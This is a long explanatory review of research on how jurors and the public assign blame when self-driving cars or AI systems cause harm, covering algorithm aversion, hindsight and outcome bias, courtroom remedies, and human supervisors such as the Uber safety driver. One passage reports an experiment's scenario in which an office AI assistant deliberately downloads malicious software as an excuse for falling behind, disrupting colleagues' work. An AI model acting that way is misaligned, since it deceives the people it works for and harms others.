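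Researchers have since begun to ask when people prefer algorithms, rather than whether they like them in general. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a 2020 literature review that found aversion in medicine, business and driving but appreciation in visual estimates and news selection. In a 2025 *Psychological Bulletin* paper, Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined the results of 163 studies and found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans at a task and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise, they tended to prefer a human.

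All of this research is about whether people choose to use an algorithm, but jurors assign blame after the harm has happened. Someone who distrusts an algorithm does not necessarily blame it more. A juror who refuses to ride in driverless cars because she expects them to crash may not be surprised when one does. She might blame the car very little and the company a great deal for putting it on the road. A juror who rode in one every day and trusted it might feel badly let down and blame the car more.

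Jurors also see different evidence from Dietvorst's participants, who watched the model make many predictions, most of them better than a human's. A jury usually hears about a machine because it was involved in an accident, and may hear little about the thousands of uneventful trips before the accident. If seeing errors turns people against algorithms, a trial could easily have that effect. But a juror has to decide whether the defendant was careless on one occasion, not whether to rely on the machine in future.

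The best way to find out whether aversion causes blame would be to measure both in the same people. A few studies come close by measuring trust. Zhang and colleagues asked about both trust and blame in their 2023 study of cars that swerve. In the five scenarios in which participants blamed the computer more than the human driver, they also trusted it less. These are group averages, so they do not show that the individuals who trusted the computer least blamed it most. Participants also answered both questions after reading about the crash, which may have influenced their trust as well as their blame.

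Joo's results suggest that people can blame an AI more without being more averse to it. Participants found the AI with a name and a dog more at fault, but they did not trust it less, like it less or feel more threatened by it. However, in a study of crashes that were not the automated car's fault, distrustful people were more likely to hold the company liable. Unlike Dietvorst's, none of these studies gave participants a choice with money at stake, so the connection between aversion and blame remains largely an assumption.

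### When one machine's mistake counts against the others

Jurors could also distrust an AI because of earlier incidents involving other AIs. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, examined whether people hold one AI's wrongdoing against other AIs. In their scenario, an office assistant deliberately downloads malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupts everyone else's work. In a neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and nothing goes wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to behave immorally.

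In the first experiment (about 720 people), the assistant was either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. Its misconduct made participants think worse of chatbots in general (from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale where higher is worse) and of personal assistants in general (from 2.67 to 3.49). The difference between the increases was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment (684 people), the assistant was called Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, but when Ezal was a human, the rating for humans hardly changed (4.05 to 4.15). Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as all rather alike but know from experience how much humans vary.

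"Double standard" is a slightly misleading name for this result, because even after reading about a malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. Their opinion of humans was already low, and reading about a malicious human did not lower it further. According to the article, misconduct in the first experiment damaged the chatbot's own rating more than the human's, but the published averages show the reverse, with the chatbot's rating worsening by 1.90 points and the human's by 2.63.

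Other research supports the broader finding. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Chiara Longoni's team, with more than 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programs. An algorithm's error lowered people's opinion of other algorithms more than a human's error lowered their opinion of other humans. If jurors think this way, a crash involving a competitor's car could hurt a company in court. Neither set of experiments tested that, since participants rated the machines' general character or competence rather than deciding who was at fault for a new accident.

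### Expectations, betrayal and unfamiliarity

The crash results fit high expectations of machines better than distrust of them. In the Path Model's terms, people who expect a computer to react instantly think it has more capacity to prevent a crash. If high expectations are the reason, people should blame a machine more than a human only when they think machines are good at the task. Zhang and colleagues found weak support for this when they compared sudden hazards with a stopped bus, but Franklin and colleagues' participants also blamed the machine more in novel situations.

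Expectations can also increase blame for people who are not driving. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for an accident than they held taxi passengers. This was because participants expected the occupants to have foreseen what might happen when they chose to use a driverless car, not because the occupants seemed to have more control.

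Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied betrayal and found that people react more strongly to harm from something that was supposed to protect them. In one of their experiments, which Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, students awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a defective fire alarm caused a fire than when a defective refrigerator did. Companies advertise self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, so jurors could see a crash as a broken promise. Marchant and Bazzi say that juries are likely to hold overstated safety claims, secrecy and deception against a manufacturer.

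Betrayal cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues described the human driver and the computer as having equally good safety records, and participants still blamed the computer more. Researchers could test the betrayal explanation by keeping the crash the same and varying only what the company had promised. If betrayal matters, participants should blame a company that advertised its car as "safer than any human" more than one that advertised it as cheap.

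Unfamiliarity may contribute too. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite research on normality bias, the tendency to react more harshly when harm follows from something unusual. Jurors blame a doctor more for a bad result after an unconventional treatment than after a standard one, and the same goes for unconventional investments. If this explains the harsher judgments of self-driving cars, those judgments should soften as the cars become common. General attitudes can change fast. In surveys from the late 2010s that Rachlinski and Wistrich cite, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78 to 63 percent in a year. But fear of riding is another judgment made before any harm occurs, and blame might not fall with it. Comparing jurors from cities with and without robotaxis would be more informative.

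Naturalness bias, a preference for natural things, seems the least promising explanation. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study in which people rated 15 deaths from sulfur dioxide as a less serious harm when the gas came from a volcano than from a factory. In another, people were ten times more likely to choose a sunburn from the sun than an equally severe one from a tanning bed. But people run factories, and that difference from volcanoes has little to do with naturalness. A car driven by a human isn't very natural either, and the cited research does not isolate the effect of naturalness on blame for a crash.

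Rachlinski and Wistrich also consider hostility to corporations as an explanation. In mock-jury research, jurors have held corporations liable on more parts of a claim than individuals who did the same thing. This may matter in real trials, because replacing a driver with software usually replaces an individual defendant with a company. But hostility to corporations does not explain why Stojilović and colleagues' participants gave a taxi company about twice as much blame when its car drove itself, since the defendant was a company in both versions. There is also contrary evidence from an experiment by Charles Naquin and Terri Kurtzberg, in which people held an organization less accountable for an accident when technology rather than human error had caused it.

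### Imagining a human at the wheel

Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a driverless car crossing on green. The driverless car did nothing wrong, but people with high expectations of it might think it should have dodged. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* reports research on accidents like this, in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants still judged the company behind the car more liable than either a human driver in the same position or the maker of the human-driven car.

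The paper traces this to people's focus on the occupant's lack of control. They therefore imagine the accident with the occupant in control and assume that the occupant would have avoided it. They conclude that the technology stopped the occupant from acting in their own interest, and they hold the company responsible. This pattern was more common among people who did not trust automated vehicles.

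This is the counterfactual thinking that Spellman describes, and it could explain some of the extra blame for companies. People with high expectations compare the machine with a perfect machine, but here they compare it with an idealized human who notices everything and reacts in time. Lawyers could challenge that comparison with evidence such as Waymo's estimate that an attentive human would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at a higher speed. Such evidence might help a company a good deal if jurors are imagining an unrealistically good driver.

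### Does bias against machines cost lives?

In *Robophobia* (2022), the legal scholar Woods argues that people hold machines to unreasonable standards and that this harms other people. About 40,000 people die on American roads every year, mostly without national news coverage, while a single death involving a self-driving car makes headlines around the world. Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests after Herzberg's death but announced no special measures after crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state that year. Woods finds the same attitude in medicine, where some patients prefer a human provider even after learning that a robot would be more effective.

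Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a study in which people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waiting for cars that safe could lead to many avoidable deaths. If cars that were only 10 percent safer than human drivers did all the driving, and deaths fell in proportion, about 4,000 fewer Americans would die each year.

Much of Woods's evidence, however, is about people refusing to use machines, rather than about how they assign blame. A strict jury makes each accident more expensive, and whether that slows adoption depends on how safe the machine is. Suppose that juries make a company pay 50 percent more per crash than they would make a human driver pay. If its cars crash 80 percent less often, its total bill is 30 percent of the human drivers' bill (0.2 × 1.5). If they crash 10 percent less often, its bill is 35 percent higher than the human drivers' (0.9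 × 1.5). Extra strictness is therefore most likely to keep out machines that are slightly safer than people, and much less likely to keep out far safer ones. In practice the company's disadvantage would be greater, because individual drivers rarely pay more than their insurance covers.

Some of Woods's examples are also less one-sided than they look. He notes that the police called the Uber crash unavoidable for any driver, human or machine. But Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking, which is a good reason to be angry with the company. Woods also cites Tesla's figures of one accident per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous system engaged, against one per 492,000 miles for American cars overall. These figures do not show that the software drove seven times more safely than a person, because drivers mostly used it on highways, where crashes are rarer, and were supposed to be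 supervising it.

There are good reasons for being somewhat stricter with machines. If software makes a mistake, every car running the same version may make it in the same situation, whereas one human driver's mistake is weak evidence of how other people drive. The company can also correct the fault across the whole fleet, which no individual driver can do, so making it pay may prevent more accidents. Woods accepts part of the case for caution, acknowledging that badly designed algorithms can worsen discrimination and that people sometimes rely too heavily on machines they distrusted at first.

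These reasons justify strictness only when the machine or its maker did something wrong. They give a jury no reason to blame a company for a crash that another driver caused, or for a competitor's faulty software when the two companies use different systems.

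## How does knowing the outcome change the judgment of what was careful?

Jurors know that the harm happened, but the defendant did not know at the time that it would. Under the law, they are supposed to set this knowledge aside when they decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. Most people find this hard, whether a human or a machine caused the harm, and psychologists have identified two separate biases that interfere.

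Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He gave five groups the same background and asked them how likely each of four endings had been, such as a British victory. He told one group nothing about how the conflict ended. He told each of the other four a different ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Sanchirico (2003) reports in *Finding Error* that each of these four groups tended to rate its own ending as more probable than the other groups did.

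Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the known risk is the same. Peters describes an experiment in which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told people that 8 percent of patients die from a certain heart bypass operation, then asked them to evaluate a surgeon's decision to operate. Those who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision more favorably than those who read that it had failed. Both groups knew the risk was 8 percent, so misremembering it cannot easily explain the difference.

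A juror with hindsight bias thinks the danger was obvious, while one with outcome bias may accept that the danger was small and still think worse of the person who took the risk. An expert who establishes the true risk could correct hindsight bias, but might not change the mind of a juror with outcome bias.

### How a misjudged risk becomes negligence

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution's cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

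Suppose a delivery company could have paid $100 for an extra inspection that would have prevented a $10,000 accident. If the risk of the accident was 0.5 percent, the expected loss was $50, so the company was entitled to skip the inspection. If jurors look back and put the risk at 3 percent, the expected loss becomes $300, which makes skipping the inspection negligent. An error of 2.5 percentage points in the estimated risk reverses the verdict, even if both sides agree on the cost of the inspection and the size of the loss. Serious accidents are usually rare, so errors of this size could easily decide a case.

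Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each watched a slide show with a half-hour audiotape about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city had to decide whether to employ a bridge operator through the winter, when the river was normally frozen. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river and cause a flood. Employing the operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring the operator made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. The tape gave this threshold, and participants only had to judge whether the probability exceeded it.

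One group heard the evidence as members of a planning committee that had not yet made the decision. Another group, acting as jurors, heard almost the same evidence, but in their version the city had not hired an operator, a barge and ice had become stuck under the bridge during the first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. A third group heard the trial with extra instructions from the judge, who reminded them that hindsight is "always 20/20" and told them to consider how events could have turned out differently before estimating the probability.

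| Group | Would hire the operator, or held the city liable |
|---|---|
| Committee, before any flood | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Jurors, after the flood | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| Jurors with the extra instructions | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

About three quarters of the committee thought the operator wasn't worth the money, and more than half of the jurors found the city negligent for reaching the same conclusion. The instructions made almost no difference. But because the groups were so small, the true gap between the committee and the jurors could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 59 percentage points, and the experiment can't rule out that the instructions help a good deal.

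The evidence on the tape seems to support the committee. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8 percent, and a flood also required something to block the bridge. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people in general may underestimate risks before anything has gone wrong. If so, hindsight could make their estimates more accurate. Even then, jurors would be punishing defendants for not taking precautions that most sensible people would have rejected at the time.

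Some participants may have picked a side first and a probability afterwards. Committee members who favored the operator gave an average estimate of 16 percent, and jurors who held the city liable averaged 18 percent. Those who decided the other way averaged about 7 percent in both groups. One would expect these averages if people chose a figure just above or below 10 percent to match a decision they had already made. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that this explains the verdicts. They left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff has to prove the case, and including it might have helped the city.

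### From risk to blame

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń traced the effect from estimates of risk to judgments of negligence, blame and punishment, using ten experiments with a total of 2,043 people. In their main scenario, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She believes it will not flood this year, so she spends the money for flood protection on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. In one version, the river stays low. In the other, a sudden downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

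In the first experiment, 169 people each read one of the two versions. Those who read about the deaths thought the flood had been more likely (d = 0.66) and Ms. Russel was more negligent (d = 0.61) and more blameworthy (d = 0.70). They also thought she deserved much more punishment (d = 1.18). These effects are several times larger than the difference of 0.16 between a human driver and a self-driving car in the largest crash experiment.

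The statistical analysis suggests that knowing about the flood made it seem more foreseeable, which made Ms. Russel seem more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. After Kneer and Skoczeń accounted for perceived foreseeability and negligence, the outcome had no significant remaining effect on blame, but about two thirds of its effect on punishment was direct. Participants always answered the questions in the same order, with probability first and punishment last, so their earlier answers may have influenced the later ones. If the pattern holds in civil trials, correcting jurors' view of the risk would change findings of negligence more than awards of punitive damages.

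To test whether people simply think outcomes ought to count, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 other people both versions side by side, with a different farmer in each. About 80 percent rated the two farmers equally negligent and more than 60 percent rated them equally blameworthy, but only 49 percent thought they deserved the same punishment. So most people reject the outcome's influence on judgments of negligence once they can see it, which is good evidence that this influence is a mistake by their own standards. A second scenario, about a man speeding through a usually deserted intersection, produced much the same results.

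### Outcomes as evidence

A bad outcome can also be a legitimate reason to suspect carelessness, because careless people cause harm more often. The legal essay *Hindsight Evidence* makes this case using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose 10 percent of actors are careless and cause harm 5 percent of the time, while the careful ones cause harm 1 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 actors, the 1,000 careless ones will cause 50 harms and the 9,000 careful ones will cause 90. If we know only that an actor caused one of these 140 harms, the probability that the actor was careless is 50/140, or about 36 percent, up from 10 percent.

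The harm has raised the probability of carelessness from 10 to 36 percent, so a juror who disregarded it would be losing useful information. But 36 percent is well short of "more likely than not", which is what the plaintiff has to show. A second, independent harm by the same actor would raise it to about 74 percent. Jurors should also avoid counting the harm twice. If a juror starts from a belief about the share of defendants who were careless, that belief already takes the harm into account.

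American courts disagree about whether jurors should hear evidence discovered only after the defendant acted. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat, and a search then found no weapon. A federal appeals court held that the jury should not hear about the search, because the officer could not have known its result when he fired. The dissenting judges thought the search result could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. In a negligence case, the court cannot keep evidence of the harm from the jury, because the plaintiff has to prove it.

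Sanchirico argues that it is rational to use an outcome to judge what someone else should have known if that person was in a position to know the risk and is now unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. An AI company could easily meet both conditions. It has test results and incident reports that jurors have never seen, and if it discloses little of this, they can reasonably suspect that the risk was higher than the company admits. Full disclosure would weaken that inference, unless the records show that the company knew about the problem.

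A single harm is also much less informative when the error rate is already known. Suppose a driving system has completed 10 million trips and injured someone on 100 of them, or one in 100,000. One more injury raises the estimated rate by only 1 percent. A juror who concluded from that one injury that the system was generally dangerous would be ignoring the far better evidence of its 10 million trips. *Hindsight Evidence* similarly distinguishes an individual outcome from a large, representative sample, from which experts can draw much firmer conclusions.

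A company can still be negligent when its error rate is known. Jurors no longer have to guess at P in Hand's formula, and can ask whether the company should have accepted that rate. Suppose a $2 million software change would have prevented all 100 injuries, which cost an average of $50,000 each. The change would have prevented $5 million in harm, so omitting it was negligent, even though the risk on any one trip was tiny. The company would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen injuries it had been counting.

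A car's overall crash rate can also be a poor guide to how safe it is in a particular situation. A car with an excellent record across 10 million trips may have driven past only a few hundred school queues, and a recent update may have changed how it handles them. A single crash at a school queue would be much stronger evidence of a problem than it would seem when judged against all 10 million trips.

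### Logs, replays and simulations

Automated systems often leave a much fuller record than people do. To work out what Dana, the hypothetical van driver, could have done, jurors would rely mainly on witnesses and her own memory. With a self-driving car, they may see what the sensors detected and when the software reacted, and compare this with a simulation of the same crash at a lower speed. Jurors who watched the six seconds before Uber's car hit Elaine Herzberg, already knowing she died, could pick out the exact moment when braking would have saved her.

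Roese and Vohs (2012) warn that new technologies for visualizing data may strengthen hindsight bias. Some evidence comes from *The Propensity Effect*, a 2006 experiment by Neal Roese's team in which people judged traffic situations from either a computer animation or text with a diagram. Conklin (2022) reports in *I Knew It All Along* that hindsight bias was more than twice as large with the animation.

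Stopping a crash animation just before impact may not prevent biased judgments. Roese's team found that viewers who had not seen the ending could become overconfident that a crash was coming, and named this the propensity effect. It occurred only with animations, and only when viewers made their judgment close to the moment of the crash. A lawyer who freezes a replay one second before impact could therefore make the crash look inevitable even to someone who doesn't know it happened.

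The same records could also help correct hindsight bias. A replay shows one encounter with a known ending, but engineers can run the same software through thousands of similar encounters and count the crashes to estimate how likely the crash was beforehand. That estimate depends on who chooses the encounters, since a company could pick easy ones and a plaintiff could pick hard ones. Roese's team studied ordinary traffic accidents, so researchers would still need to test how logs and simulations from automated cars affect jurors.

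Hindsight can also make the missing precaution look more obvious than it was. Engineers must consider a great many possible hazards before they release a system. After the Santa Monica crash, a child running out from a queue of cars near a school looks like a hazard they should have ranked first. Jurors would have to ask how serious it seemed at the time compared with the others. Test plans and risk assessments dated before the crash would be better evidence of that than anything an engineer says afterward.

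### Does the outcome matter more for machines?

If people judge machines mainly by the harm they cause, as Hidalgo's model implies, the outcome should affect blame for a machine more than blame for a human. Experiments that vary both the outcome and the agent have produced conflicting results. For example, the 2023 and 2026 studies by Zhang and colleagues reached different conclusions about whether people blame a computer driver more than a human only after a collision. Manoli and colleagues describe a study by Hong in which 248 people read about a car accident whose victim either survived or died. Participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver in both cases, and blame was higher when the victim died.

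Stuart and Kneer (2021) found a very different pattern in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. In their experiment, 513 Americans read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In one ending, a dry season made the pollution severe and many people became ill. In the other, heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered.

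When people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than they did when nobody was harmed, and less than they blamed the employee or the subcontractor. Stuart and Kneer suggest that a serious harm makes people look for someone who can properly be held responsible, and that a robot does not seem to fit that description. But all their questions were about Jarvis, so the study can't show whether participants blamed the farming company instead. What Jarvis knew affected judgments of how wrong the action was much more than the outcome did (partial η² = 0.19 against 0.02), and the effect of knowledge was about the same for all three kinds of agent.

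Differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to conflict. Someone was hurt in both versions of Hong's accident, whereas Stuart and Kneer compared a serious harm with no harm. Their story also mentioned an employer who could take the blame. A robot that chooses a fertilizer may also seem a less direct cause of injury than a car that hits someone.

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 participants read about a person driving with an AI assistant that could only give warnings, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided the crash. Participants rated the responsibility of both the driver and the assistant from −100 to 100.

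Participants gave an active AI assistant much more credit when the car avoided a crash than blame when it crashed. The assistant's responsibility rating was 86 points higher when the car avoided the crash, while the driver's differed by only about 3 points. After a crash, participants rated the driver as 68 points more responsible than the assistant, but they considered the two about equally responsible for avoiding one. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

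Rating responsibility differently depending on whether there was a crash is not necessarily a bias. A warning that works helps to prevent a crash, but a correct warning that the driver fails to act on does not cause one. Longin and colleagues also ran the crash and no-crash versions as separate stages instead of assigning people to them at random, which weakens the comparison between outcomes. In a follow-up with 194 people, all of whom read about a crash, switching on a warning device without AI did not significantly change how responsible they thought the driver or the device was. Switching on the AI version had lowered the driver's rating by 28 points and raised the assistant's by 47.

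Neither Stuart and Kneer nor Longin and colleagues asked participants how likely the harm had been beforehand, so their results show how outcomes affect blame and credit, but not whether hindsight bias is stronger when people judge machines. Researchers could test this by adapting the Duluth experiment so that half the participants judge a human's decision and half judge a machine's. They could then compare, within each half, the probability estimates of participants who were told about the flood and those who weren't.

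### What courts could do about it

The easiest remedy is an instruction from the judge, but the evidence for it is mixed. Conklin thought earlier attempts had failed because jurors received the warning too late. He had 132 people read about either a prank that led to a heart attack or a political rally that led to two murders. Half first read that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of things they know have happened, and that they should try to view the facts as someone who doesn't know the outcome. Their average estimate of the likelihood of injury was 41.9 percent, compared with 56.0 percent for those who got no warning.

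That is a large reduction, but Conklin had no group that judged the risk without knowing the outcome, so the warning may have brought people closer to an unbiased estimate or simply led them to give lower numbers. Timing may not be the whole explanation. Kamin and Rachlinski's judge gave part of the instruction before the witnesses testified, although after describing the flood. Conklin also describes an experiment on lawsuits against auditors, in which a plain definition of hindsight bias had no effect. A stronger version that called the use of outcome information "certainly inappropriate and unfair" worked, even though participants read it after the facts of the case.

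Asking jurors to consider other outcomes seems to work better when the alternatives are specific. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors had to think of alternatives themselves, and nobody checked whether they did. In one of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, participants read both possible endings of the flood story and then learned which had occurred. The researchers also tried having people estimate the risk before they learned the outcome, and having an expert witness put the chance of a flood at 5 percent. The table shows how much ratings still differed between the good and bad outcomes, in standard deviations.

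| Remedy | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first experiment) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimating the risk before learning the outcome | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Reading both possible endings | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Expert states a 5% risk | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Across both scenarios, the expert and the alternative endings significantly reduced the effect of the outcome on negligence and blame, but estimating the risk beforehand did not. Jurors could hardly make such an estimate anyway, since they know from the start that something went wrong. Defense lawyers could describe alternative endings in their arguments. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to write some down, though Conklin considers written exercises impractical at trial.

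Expert evidence about the risk should be especially useful for automated systems with good records, because the expert can base the figure on millions of logged decisions. But in an American trial each side chooses its own experts, so jurors may hear two very different figures. Even when they heard from a single undisputed expert, more than half of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants put the chance of a flood above 5 percent. A correct figure also doesn't always help the defendant. A 5 percent chance of a flood that could kill several people would justify spending a lot on barriers, so an unbiased juror might well find Ms. Russel negligent even if the river had stayed low.

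A judge can also split the trial so that jurors decide on liability before they hear about the plaintiff's injuries. Defendants won more often under this procedure in Horowitz and Bordens's mock trials. It should reduce the influence of injury severity, since most of the studies Peters reviews link more severe injuries to greater assessments of fault. But jurors will still know that an accident happened, because there would be no trial without one. As Conklin points out, the plaintiff may have to testify in the first phase, perhaps in a wheelchair, and some witnesses may have to appear twice.

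Peters is wary of reforms that only help defendants. Jurors may also have biases that favor defendants, such as distrust of plaintiffs' motives, and many injured people never manage to bring a claim. If these advantages offset hindsight bias, which helps plaintiffs, removing that bias alone could make verdicts less accurate. He recommends first trying more even-handed changes, such as requiring unanimous verdicts, explaining hindsight bias to jurors and telling them to discuss the facts before they vote. Having judges decide instead would not avoid the problem, since judges show hindsight bias too.

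## Who is blamed when a person was supposed to supervise the machine?

A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber.

The federal NTSB report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) confirms that Uber's driving system was active at the time. The system never correctly identified Herzberg or detected that she was moving into the car's path, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking were both off, METRO Magazine reported, so Uber was relying on Vasquez to prevent a crash.

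She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB. The authorities said she was streaming the television show *The Voice* on her phone and looking down just before the impact. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program Uber employees used for work.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The NTSB had named her failure to watch the road as the main cause. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to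 cross outside a crosswalk. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty and Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives, no trial jury judged Vasquez or Uber.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and the system's reputation stays intact. Elish called this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that buckles in a collision so that the people inside don't take the full force.

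Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* describes one of Elish's examples, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. A faulty part made the autopilot disconnect over the Atlantic, the pilots made a series of errors, and all 228 people on board died. Air France was already replacing that part on its other aircraft, but the public and the official report focused on the pilots and treated the part largely as an afterthought.

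Vasquez fits this description only in part. Watching the road was within her control, and she wasn't doing it. But people are bad at supervising automation. Avery reviews decades of research showing that they stop paying attention, trust it too much and lose practice at the task. Uber could have planned for this, but only Vasquez received a criminal penalty.

American product law already takes some account of inattentive supervisors. Avery quotes a warning in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, that users may not pay attention to instructions. A company that can reasonably design a risk out of a product is not allowed to only warn people about it. A design that depends on a bored human to catch the software's mistakes could therefore be defective even if the human was also careless.

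Unlike case histories such as Flight 447, experiments can compare how much blame a human supervisor receives when a machine fails first and when another person does.

### One mistake or two

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments in which American participants read stories, most of them about a car with two drivers. The primary driver steered, while the secondary driver monitored the primary driver and could override it. Cars with a human primary driver and a machine secondary driver resembled Toyota's Guardian system, and cars with those roles reversed resembled Tesla's Autopilot. For comparison, some participants read about cars with two human drivers, two machine drivers or only one driver.

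In the main experiments, the car always killed a pedestrian it could have avoided. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In others, as in the Uber crash, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve away, so both made a mistake. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility separately, from 0 to 100. For the machine, they rated either the car or the company that made it.

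When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, by 64 points in the first experiment and 58 in the second. Whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five experiments.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Story | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
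|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Choice between hitting one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 online workers | Realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US | Realistic news article | 2.6 |

The difference arose mainly because participants blamed the machine less when a human was involved. In the second experiment, they gave a fully automated car that failed to swerve an average blame rating of 75.6. They gave the machine 59.5 when a human was supposed to be supervising it, and 48.5 when it was supervising a human.

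Awad and Levine conclude that juries would tend to absolve manufacturers when the human driver and the automated system both made mistakes. If jury verdicts set the safety standard for shared-control cars, companies would have too little reason to improve the cars, so federal rules might have to set the standard instead. Awad and Levine cite the precedent that before the 1960s, Americans attributed car crashes to bad driving, and manufacturers rarely had to pay when occupants were hurt. Cars became better at protecting occupants only after regulation required it.

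The direction of this effect is well established, but its size is not. The last two experiments used the same design two months apart, and the gap fell from 10.7 points among online workers to 2.6 in the representative sample. Since jurors come from the general population, the smaller figure is probably the better guide. In that sample, the averages were roughly 69 for the human and 67 for the machine, so a jury that divided fault in proportion to them would assign 49 percent to the machine's side. Even with the 17.5-point gap from the second experiment, the machine's side would get 43 percent. A company would pay somewhat less than it otherwise might, but it would still bear much of the fault.

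When a machine overrides a human and causes a crash by itself, people blame the machine. But a driver who tries to correct the override and fails may have made a mistake too. Awad and Levine also worry that drivers who understand this might decide it is legally safer to do nothing.

### After a handoff

Avery studied handoffs, in which an automated system passes control to a person. In the first experiment, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read 16 short accident reports. In one, a car had been driving itself for hours when heavy rain blocked its cameras' view. It signaled the human to take over, and an accident happened moments later. In another, the human hit another vehicle while changing lanes an hour after taking over. Participants marked who was at fault on a slider from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault.

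The average was 12.5. Avery repeated the experiment with two new groups of 30, replacing the AI at the end of the slider. One group saw the AI's developers there instead, and the average was again 12.5. The other saw the company that created the AI, and the average was 15.4. Another 35 people judged one accident each and answered separate questions about fault, blame, cause, legal liability and legal responsibility. They pointed to the human on every question, with no significant difference between the questions. Avery calls this pattern "fumble bias".

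"Bias" is too strong a word for most of these results. The human was driving at the moment of impact in all 16 accidents, and in several had been driving for ten minutes or more. Someone who hits another car while changing lanes is normally at fault, regardless of who was driving an hour earlier. The Florida accident is a better test because the human had almost no time to react. When participants could blame the developers, it was the only one of the 16 accidents in which they did not assign significantly more fault to the human, after Avery corrected for the number of tests. This suggests that participants took the human's disadvantage into account when it was extreme.

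The crash stories are also a poor match for the case that opens Avery's article. Avery says Uber's system handed control to Vasquez at the last second, but according to the NTSB, the system was controlling the car when it hit Herzberg.

Avery's second experiment had a proper comparison group. Its 130 participants read about a judge setting bail for a 26-year-old Black man accused of assault and battery. Bail of $5,000 would have been more standard, but an adviser recommended $40,000 and the judge agreed. The man couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Researchers later concluded that racial bias might have influenced the decision. The adviser was an AI for half the participants and a human expert with an equally good record for the other half.

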